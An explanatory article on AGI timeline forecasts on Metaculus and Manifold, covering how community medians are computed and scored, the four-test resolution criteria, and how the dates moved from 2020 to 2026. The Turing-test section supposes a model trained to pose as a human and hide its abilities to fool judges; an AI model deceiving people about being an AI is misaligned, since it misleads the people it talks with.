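# AGI timeline forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

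## What is an AGI forecast on a platform, and how is it made?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. Since 2020, forecasting websites and betting markets have published running estimates of when such a system will arrive. One of the most widely cited comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast public events. The question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" When checked between July and October 2026, the forecast was 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed.

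The first date is the median: the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived by 8 November 2030, and a 50% chance that it will come later or never. The other two dates are the quartiles, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The lower quartile is a little over two and a half years before the median, while the upper is about six years after it, because AGI could arrive very late but not very early. In August 2025, the table on the question's page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), showed a 1.4% probability beyond the year 2199.

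All these dates refer to an event defined by the question's resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how the question is settled. Metaculus has a "strong" AGI question and an older "weak" one with easier tests, whose median at the same reading was 3 September 2027.

### One forecaster's curve

A forecaster answers a date question on Metaculus by using sliders to adjust a bell-shaped curve (a logistic distribution) over a time axis, rather than typing in a year. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) describes a version in which a square on the slider marks the median and a circle on each side marks a quartile. Dragging the square moves the whole curve, and dragging the circles makes it wider or narrower.

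A single bell curve is often too simple for an AGI forecast. A forecaster might think that current methods will either reach AGI soon or stall, leaving the world to wait decades for new ideas. Metaculus lets her combine up to five curves and set a weight on each, so she could put 60% on a narrow curve around 2029 and 40% on a broad one around 2060. Her median would then fall in the early 2030s, which neither scenario singles out. A median reported in the news may therefore be nobody's best guess.

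The time axis of the strong AGI question ends in December 2199, but its upper bound is open, so forecasters can also assign some probability to later dates. When making a forecast, they can see the crowd's current median and quartiles, as *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) points out.

### From many curves to one date

Metaculus calls its combined forecast the community prediction. The site uses only the latest forecast from each person and excludes bots by default. It numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. On a yes-or-no question, the result is a weighted median of the probabilities. On a date question, Metaculus combines the forecasters' weighted probability curves into one distribution. The published median is the date at which its cumulative probability passes 50%, and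 the quartiles are the dates at which it passes 25% and 75%.

A small example shows the mechanism, if each forecaster's curve is boiled down to a single date. Five people say 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038 and 2060. Without weights, the median is the middle date, 2033. A sixth person arrives and says 2027. Now there are two middle dates, 2030 and 2033, and the median is halfway between them, in mid-2031. With Metaculus's weights the newcomer has more pull:

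| Date | Order of entry | Share of weight before the newcomer | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6th (newcomer) | – | 28.4% |
| 2028 | 2nd | 14.1% | 10.1% |
| 2030 | 4th | 25.3% | 18.1% |
| 2033 | 3rd | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| 2038 | 5th | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| 2060 | 1st | 9.3% | 6.7% |

If we add the shares from the top, the running total first passes 50% at 2033 before the newcomer arrives and at 2030 afterwards, so one person has moved the date by three years. But the forecaster at 2060 could switch to 2150 without changing the unweighted median, whereas the plain average of the original five dates would rise by 18 years. The main attraction of a median is that it takes many people to move it, and one person with an extreme view can't.

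With 1,900 forecasters, a single entrant matters far less, but recent forecasts still count for much more than old ones. If all 1,900 forecasts still stand, the newest one gets a little over 1% of the weight, and the newest 60 or so together get about half. The total number of forecasters therefore overstates how many people are setting the date at any moment.

By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner confirms it. This does little to remove stale forecasts from the strong AGI question. That question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years.

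There are other ways to weight forecasts. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) gave every Metaculus forecaster the same weight. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, estimate when the pattern of forecasts on a question changed and use that to weight a median. Metaculus long published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction had 0.108. The Brier score measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

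### Why honesty pays, and how little it pays here

Metaculus scores its forecasters, and a badly chosen scoring rule would reward them for exaggerating. Suppose the score were the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six on a fair die, which has a chance of about 17%. Someone who reports 17% would average 0.72, while someone who reports 5% would average 0.80 with a less honest forecast.

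Metaculus instead builds its scores on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score and its slope are:

E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

dE/dq = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p

The curve peaks at that point, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Metaculus rescales the logarithm so that a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100, and calls the result the Baseline score. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of +28. If she reports 90%, her expected score falls to +21, and if she reports 99%, it falls to −34, because she loses so many points if the answer is no.

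When a question asks for a date, the score depends on the height of the forecaster's curve on the date the event happens. A tall, narrow curve around 2030 earns many points if AGI arrives in 2030 and loses many if it arrives in 2045. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve so that no miss can lose infinitely many points.

Metaculus also gives a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question. This tempts forecasters to copy the community prediction, which earns a decent score because it is more accurate than most of the individuals who contribute to it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reported one author's estimate that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the crowd. That author was a top-50 forecaster on the site, but his estimate was for an older points system that Metaculus has since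 replaced. Metaculus now hides the community prediction for a while when a question opens, though that can't do much to prevent copying on a question that has been open since 2020.

The bigger difficulty with the AGI question is how long it stays open. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. The zeros are needed because some questions, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Without them, forecasters could raise their scores by reporting nearly 100% at the start and lowering it near the end.

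On a question scheduled to run for 179 years, though, the zeros dominate the score. If AGI arrives on the current median date, only about ten of those years would carry a score, so someone who had averaged +100 since the first day would finish with less than +6, and someone who joined in late 2026 with about +2. If AGI never arrives, forecasters won't receive their scores until December 2199. The rule still gives them no reason to lie, but it gives them hardly any reason to work hard or update their forecasts. The platform therefore relies mostly on their goodwill. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards and cash tournaments among its forecasters' motives, but puts most weight on the wish to be right, to learn and to contribute to a public resource. Those motives may well be enough for many of them. But the scoring system, which is the usual argument for trusting a platform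 over a pundit, is a weaker reason for trust on this question than on one that closes next month.

### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction market produces a forecast through trading. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives before 2030 and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% values the contract at 40 cents, so she buys it, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% buys the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI does not arrive in time. It costs 70 cents and he values it at 80, and his buying pushes the price of the first contract down. The price settles where these pressures balance, and an observer can read 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30%.

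A contract's price only roughly matches the probability that traders give the event, because a trader with more money moves the price further, and because money held in a contract for years could have earned interest elsewhere. A set of contracts with different deadlines can approximate a full probability distribution over dates. If "before 2030" costs 30 cents and "before 2033" costs 50, the market's median is the end of 2032.

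Some markets use play money. On Manifold, the best known of these for AI questions, traders bet a currency that they cannot cash out. They risk their reputation, but they don't lose savings when a price is wrong or earn money by correcting it.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's strong AGI question, including its criteria. In April 2026 it displayed 2036, compared with Metaculus's 2030. Part of this gap may arise because Manifold displays an expected year, which is an average, while Metaculus displays a median. A few very late possibilities raise an average much more than a median. The original five dates in the example above have a median of 2033 and an average of almost 2038.

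### Whose forecast is it?

*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) put the Metaculus community at about 15,000 forecasters. According to the paper, registration is free and the platform collects no demographic data, so nobody knows exactly who these forecasters are. Their activity is also very uneven. In the study's tournament data, the average forecaster made about ten predictions, but the median forecaster made only three. People who choose to forecast AGI presumably find the subject interesting, which could bias their dates, probably toward earlier ones. Market users also select themselves, but they stake something on their forecasts.

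Other projects pick their forecasters. Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters for some clients and requires them to have at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience, high scores and clear written reasoning. Superforecaster is a better-known label for someone with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually from the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock helped to lead. Tetlock's work showed that combined forecasts on geopolitical questions could beat those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

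A domain expert, by contrast, qualifies through knowledge of AI or its risks, and may never have made a scored forecast. It isn't obvious whether this knowledge or a forecasting record matters more for AGI. Nobody has a record of forecasting events like this one, and skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

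Experts' views usually reach the public through surveys, which question a chosen group once. Respondents aren't scored and normally don't see one another's answers, so they have less reason to be careful than tournament forecasters and less opportunity to copy. Surveys also need their own rule for combining many answers into one curve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, asked each of them for three probabilities or years, fitted a continuous curve to each person's answers, and took the median of the curves' parameters. An earlier survey had averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. The newer method gave a steeper combined curve, which looks like a more confident forecast even though individual respondents were no more certain.

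## What must an AI do to settle Metaculus's AGI questions?

On each of Metaculus's two AGI questions, forecasters predict when a single AI system will pass all four of the question's tests. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. He picked tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. The strong question followed seven months later, with tasks that at least some humans can do.

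The weak question's thresholds below come from a copy of *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) as it stood in March 2023. The strong question's thresholds come from a March 2026 snapshot in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, except the programming score, which comes from Manifold's copy of the Metaculus criteria.

| | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
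| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average across all subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of a 2015–2020 SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

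Both questions also require a "unified" system. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rule excludes a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player that have simply been combined.

A single system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on the last one it becomes able to pass. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI will pass two of the tests by the end of 2027 and gives each of the other two a 70% chance. If those two are independent, the chance that AI will pass both by then is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Her median date is therefore just after the end of 2027, even though she thinks AI will probably pass each test before then.

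### Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Metaculus names Winogrande as a suitable test. Winogrande is a large collection of these sentences, and its makers filtered out those where a program could guess the answer from word associations.

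In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four weak tests met. He credited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with passing the Winograd test. That is generous to GPT-3, which got just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas but only about 78% on Winogrande. GPT-4 got 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. AI companies have since mostly moved on to harder benchmarks, but it would be very surprising if a 2026 model failed the test.

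Mollick's claim that GPT-4 passed the SAT test is better supported. A score of 600 out of 800 put a student at the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. Metaculus asks for images of the exam pages, while OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. Current models, however, routinely read scanned pages. They also solve much harder mathematics problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

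The March 2023 text of the SAT test allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in an AI's training data. Large language models learn from much of the public web, where practice exams are easy to find, so a strict reader could have disqualified GPT-4 and probably every large model after it. Metaculus appears to have dropped the limit since. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, for example, describes the SAT test with the page images but no limit on exams. An edit like this can bring the resolution date forward without any change in AI, and someone comparing forecasts from 2021 and 2026 could easily miss it.

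### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the person from the program. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind. Nobody ever won its silver medal, which was for a program that could convince the judges that the human was the machine. The contest hasn't run since 2019, so anyone who wants to meet this condition has to stage an equivalent.

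Mollick counted GPT-4.5 as passing the test. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego. Judges chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona. Taken literally, the 73% seems to meet the silver-medal standard, since judges usually mistook the human for the machine.

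Metaculus's administrators read the condition more strictly. They noted that judges in past Loebner contests had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, and inferred that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. The judges in San Diego were students and paid online participants, and five minutes gave them little time to identify the machine. On the administrators' reading, AI has probably passed two of the four tests, rather than the three Mollick counted.

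Some forecasters think the Turing test is the hardest of the four. They argue that a mainstream chatbot will fail it however capable it is, because the judge only has to ask for something the chatbot refuses to discuss, such as how to make an illegal drug. Greater ability may even hurt, since the system has to hide abilities that the person it is imitating would lack, such as proving a theorem in a minute. Companies train their products to admit to being AI and have little reason to release one that deceives informed judges. AGI Society's comparison, published a week after Astra's release, has no Turing test result for Astra, only evidence from earlier GPT models.

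On the other hand, a short instruction on how to act doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, so a company that trained a model specifically for the test would probably do much better. The obstacle seems to be a lack of interest more than a lack of ability, though nobody can be sure until someone tries this with informed judges.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The remaining condition, which Mollick considered unmet, involves *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game released for the Atari in 1984. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through Aztec temples full of traps and enemies. According to TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, he can jump and climb ladders but is poorly equipped for a fight, so he has to avoid whatever he meets.

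Montezuma's Revenge is notorious among AI researchers because learning by trial and error works badly on it. Most programs that learn Atari games begin with random moves and repeat whatever scores points. In this game, the player scores nothing until the character has climbed down some ladders, jumped over a rolling skull and reached a key, which random moves almost never achieve. Metaculus also limits practice to 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. Atari researchers usually train programs on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play.

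OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) got round the problem by starting the agent's practice games from chosen moments in a recording of a person playing. The agent scored 74,500, the best published result at the time. It wouldn't meet Metaculus's criteria, because it relied on the recording as well as the screen, and because it was a specialist that couldn't take an exam or hold a conversation.

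A general-purpose model has a big advantage because it already knows what keys and ladders are for, and there are good signs that one could now manage the game. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small, unfamiliar game-like worlds where the player must work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. According to AGI Society, the score rose to 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

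An enthusiast also had Astra play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, on its own. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls (commands from the model to other software) and cost $571 at list prices.

That works out to one tool call every 26 seconds, but Panama Joe's jumps need timing to a fraction of a second. The model would have to freeze the game between calls or write a small program to work the controls. Freezing is probably allowed, because Metaculus counts the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play. Somebody would have to rule on whether the program is a tool that a unified system made for itself or one of the cobbled-together parts that the unity rule excludes.

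In the play-money Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave two reasons for betting on No: the Atari requirement and the requirement that a single unified system meet all the criteria.

Yet Montezuma's Revenge alone doesn't seem to explain the dates on Metaculus. In late 2025 the site's forecast for *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 29 April 2026. That question requires an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes, while the weak AGI question allows 200 times as long. Yet the weak AGI forecast at about the same time was 17 October 2027, nearly a year and a half later. Only 62 people had forecast the Montezuma's Revenge question, compared with about 1,700 for weak AGI, so the two groups may simply have disagreed. If they agreed, the extra time must have come from the Turing test, the unity rule or the wait for somebody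 to run the tests.

### Why the weak question is still open

The weak question still appears to be open in December 2026. Metaculus listed it as open when checked between July and October, and there has been no news of a resolution since. This looks odd given that, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution in September to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

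None of that helps with an Atari game or a Turing test. Two different systems also shared the work, and AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the work of several. Similarly, the unity rule means a forecaster can't combine GPT-4.5's Turing result, GPT-4's SAT result and Astra's game-playing and count them as one weakly general AI, although Mollick's tally does something close to this.

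The question can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if developers state confidently and credibly that their system does. If people dispute the claim, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

No developer has claimed that its model meets Metaculus's criteria. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither named a definition or a test. OpenAI could probably settle the matter with a few weeks' work and a press release, but its model already does research mathematics, so it would gain very little from showing that the model can also finish a 1984 video game.

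The most likely explanation is that nobody has run all four tests on one system. The next most likely is the administrators' strict reading of the Turing test, which means such a run would also need capable judges and a model willing to pose as a person. AI systems may be unable to explore the 24 rooms, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and *Portal* make this less plausible than it was when Mollick wrote in February.

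The delay needn't push back the final date, because Metaculus will use the first day on which the successful system and its capabilities were publicly described, even if the judgment comes much later. If Aguirre's panel decided in 2028 that Astra had qualified all along, the answer could be September 2026. A forecaster can therefore reasonably put some probability on dates that have already passed. At the July-to-October reading, the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, and the lack of a resolution by that day doesn't yet prove the early forecasts wrong.

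### The strong question's tests

The strong question leaves less room for argument about its Turing test. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to try to unmask the machine. They have two hours, compared with five minutes in San Diego, and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. As of September 2026, nobody had published a Turing test result of any length for Astra, so there is little reason to think that a current model has met this condition.

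The model car is probably a bigger obstacle, since software alone can't build it. A robot with capable hands has to assemble many small parts by following instructions written for people, and the unity rule requires the same system to control the robot and take the exams. Here too, a single demonstration is enough. AGI Society lists reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not robotics, as the areas in which testers have evaluated Astra.

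AI has already met the current MMLU condition. MMLU has questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, and Google reported an average of 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. The condition used to be harder to meet. Manifold's copy of the criteria also requires at least 75% in every subject, but the March 2026 text on Metaculus does not. Under that requirement, one subject with badly written questions could have blocked a system that excelled at the other 56.

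It is less certain whether current models meet the APPS requirement. A program must pass every test case to count as correct, and only the model's first attempt is scored. When the benchmark appeared in 2021, the best models solved under 1% of the interview-level problems. Today's models are used to write software professionally and would presumably do very well, but few companies still report APPS scores, and AGI Society's summary of Astra's results doesn't include one. A score of 90% may also be harder to reach if some faulty test cases reject correct programs.

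In Manifold's copy of the strong question, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can also resolve it by majority vote. Unlike the panel for the weak question, this committee doesn't have to wait for a dispute, so it could decide that a system can build the model Ferrari before anyone has seen it do so.

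## How have the Metaculus dates moved since 2020?

Most of the movement in Metaculus's AGI dates came between March 2022 and spring 2023, when the weak question's median fell from 2042 to 2026 and the strong question's fell from 2057 to 2031. Neither date has moved much since. By the second half of 2026, the strong date was about a year earlier than in spring 2023, and the weak date was twenty months later.

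In the table below, the readings up to 2023 come from journalists, bloggers and forum users who wrote down the dates they saw on Metaculus. Most later readings come from saved copies of Metaculus pages. A dash marks a missing reading.

| When read | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
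| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 2045 |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| About December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
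| Late 2025 or early 2026 | November 2027 | August 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

After an early drop in 2020, the weak date rose through 2021 and fell steeply from April 2022. It rose slowly from 2023 to spring 2026, then fell again. The strong date also fell steeply from April 2022, rose in 2025 and fell again in 2026.

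### The rise of 2021 and the fall of 2022

The earliest medians come from very few forecasters. Only about 20 people had forecast on the weak question when its median was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median had dropped to 2032 by August 2020, possibly because OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of that year, but the median of such a small group can move a long way for no good reason.

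It's hard to find news that explains the rise to 2047 over the following year. Greg Colbourn, who supplied both the 2032 and 2047 readings in a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. But the AI writer gwern, commenting on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), recalled 2021 as a year full of research showing that bigger models kept getting better, which should have made the forecast date earlier.

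On 12 April 2022, Leong reported that the weak date had dropped six years, to 2036. Less than a week later it was 2033. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the drop the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and listed three pieces of AI news that coincided with it: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers had been training AI inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power.

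Alexander wasn't convinced that the news justified the drop. The drop had cut the remaining wait by about half, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. He didn't think the new systems were bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E. OpenAI had announced the original DALL-E in January 2021, and in autumn 2021 the weak date was later than it had been the summer before.

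Alexander also suggested that the forecast might have moved because of a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. At the start of April, Yudkowsky had written on LessWrong, a forum that many Metaculus forecasters read, that he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. The post contained little new argument about dates, but it frightened people, and Alexander didn't know whether that kind of fear could move a forecast.

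The date kept falling after Alexander's article came out. One of his readers logged the median in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). It was November 2032 at about 2 pm on 19 April, 14 June 2032 by 4:42 pm, and 6 February 2032 at 5:34 the next morning. Progress in AI research is unlikely to explain a nine-month drop in sixteen hours. More likely, publicity about the earlier drop was drawing new people to the question, and they were pushing the date down further.

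ChatGPT can't explain most of the 2022 drop in the weak date, because nearly all of it happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a weak median of 2028 for 31 October, a month before the release. New Savanna recorded a weak date of October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after it. It is harder to tell from timing alone what did cause the drop.

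GPT-4 is a more plausible cause of the next change in the dates. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and The Decoder reported the medians of January 2026 and October 2031 soon afterwards. But AI companies release something notable almost every month, so there will be news close to any turn in the series. Showing that a kind of news moves the date would also require checking the months when similar news came out and the date stayed the same or rose. There were several such months in 2021.

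### New forecasters or changed minds?

Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, pointed out that the April 2022 drop in the median could have come from existing forecasters moving their dates earlier or from new forecasters who already expected AGI soon. He found that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, an increase of about 25%. Another commenter counted 60 new forecasters in a few days.

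The median could have dropped noticeably even if none of the original 284 forecasters had changed their dates. Suppose all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than everyone else's. If everyone counted equally, the new median would be the 177th date out of 354. The newcomers would take up the first 70 places, so the median would be the 107th date from the original group, which is its 38th percentile.

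However, Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and the newest 70 of 354 account for about 87% of the total weight. If no earlier forecaster had updated, newcomers would have almost entirely determined the date.

The true share must have been lower, because some of the old forecasters surely updated, and anyone who updates then has one of the most recent forecasts. The published median doesn't show how many did. An analyst would need the individual forecasts to find out, and would have to recompute the median using only people who had forecast both before and after the drop.

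Halperin added that the distinction wouldn't matter in a real-money market, where anyone who thinks newcomers have pushed the price too far can profit by trading against them. On Metaculus, nobody can profit by correcting for an influx of overly alarmed newcomers.

In a reply to Gaensbauer (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, a forum user listed the medians and quartiles for 20 April and warned readers to allow for the inflow of new forecasters. But newcomers can be right, and the weak date did not return to the 2040s after the excitement passed. By spring 2023, when 747 people had forecast, it was more than six years earlier than it had been after the April 2022 inflow.

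New forecasters also kept joining. Saved copies of the strong question's Metaculus page show 1,437 forecasters in December 2024, 1,499 by February 2025 and 1,741 by August. The 242 people who joined between February and August could have held as much as 95% of the weight if nobody else had updated, so the date's rise in 2025 has the same weakness as its fall in 2022.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

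The strong median fell from 1 January 2032 in December 2024 to July 2031 around New Year, according to Longterm Wiki, and then to 4 April 2030 in February 2025. OpenAI had recently presented o1 and o3, its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Talk of very short timelines was spreading quickly among people who follow AI.

After that, both dates moved later. By 30 October the strong median was June 2033, more than three years later than in February. Another copy of the Metaculus pages, from the following weeks or months, shows a strong median of August 2033, the latest date in any reading since 2023.

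Most of the news that fits this rise is about disappointment with AI. In late October 2025, the Metaculus page for *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) displayed a Business Insider headline in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI agents would take a decade to work. His remark may have encouraged forecasters who were already moving to later dates, but it can't have started the rise, because the strong median had reached July 2032 two months earlier.

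The Metaculus dates moved later even though AI progressed faster in 2025 than most forecasters expected. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of his forecasting panel. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025. The later dates may still be defensible because the strong question also requires a robot that can build a model car, and a mathematics score is weak evidence of progress on that.

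Some evidence suggests that the 2025 rise reflected forecasters changing their minds, not only new forecasters joining. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked well-known researchers and forecasters who had each published at least two dated forecasts, so new participants can't explain the changes in any individual's forecasts. Four of them moved later during 2025, as the Metaculus community did, and only one moved earlier. All those who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

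The strong date moved earlier in two steps in 2026. It had returned to September 2032 by 15 March, according to a copy of the page stored by Longterm Wiki, and was 8 November 2030 at the newest reading, taken some time between late July and late October. There was a lot of AI news in that period. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had been improving at programming faster than the three had expected, and that such tools had suddenly become very popular and useful. Most forecasters had expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the release of GPT-6 Astra followed in September, but the newest reading may predate both.

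The weak date slipped to April 2028 in the spring, while the strong date was getting earlier, and then came back to September 2027. Forecasters had presumably noticed that nobody had run the weak question's four tests on one system, which can delay the weak date however fast AI improves.

### How much should a good forecast move?

A well-made forecast already allows for everything the forecaster expects to learn. Imagine someone forecasting whether AGI will arrive before 2032. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the coming year will bring a breakthrough, after which she would say 60%. Otherwise the year will be dull, and she would say 20%. Her forecast today should be the average of those two, weighted by how likely each one is:

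0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

If a forecaster publishes 25% but expects her number to go up, she should raise it now. Large revisions are fine, but they should cancel out on average. FutureSearch's article describes its author breaking this rule in 2026, when he felt he knew which way he would revise next and took the feeling as a reason to revise at once.

Strictly, the rule applies to the probability of a fixed event and not to a median date. The quartiles make it possible to convert one into the other, at least roughly. These are the chances that the crowd gave to strong AGI before 2032, assuming that the probability between two neighbouring quartiles is spread evenly:

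| When read | Chance of strong AGI before 2032 |
|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | just under 25% |
| Spring 2023 | just over 50% |
| December 2024 | 50% |
| February 2025 | 55% |
| 30 October 2025 | 42% |
| July–October 2026 | 55% |

The changes of 2025 and 2026 look much less dramatic this way. The median moved about three years in each direction, but the probability only fell 13 points and went back up. Because the forecast is so spread out, a modest change of opinion moves the median a long way.

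The doubling between April 2022 and spring 2023 is a bigger change, but a sound forecast could still have moved that much with a probability of up to 50%. If r is the chance that a sound forecast of 25% will at some point reach 50%, the total chance of the event must be at least r × 50%, because events with a sound forecast of 50% happen half the time. That total is 25%, so r can't be more than one half.

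The evidence against the crowd is stronger if we measure from March 2022, when the median for strong AGI was still 2057. No quartiles are available for that month, but if we assume the crowd gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2032, a sound forecast would have had at most a one-in-five chance of later rising to 50%. That is grounds for suspicion but far from proof that the forecast was unsound, and the crowd may well have been too slow to take language models seriously.

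Some drift is also reasonable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), Alexander conceded that he had been wrong about this a few months earlier, and linked to an essay by Gregory Lewis arguing that rational predictions often update predictably. For example, someone forecasting the chance of an earthquake within the year should lower it slightly after each quiet week. The small chance of a jump to 100% balances these predictable decreases.

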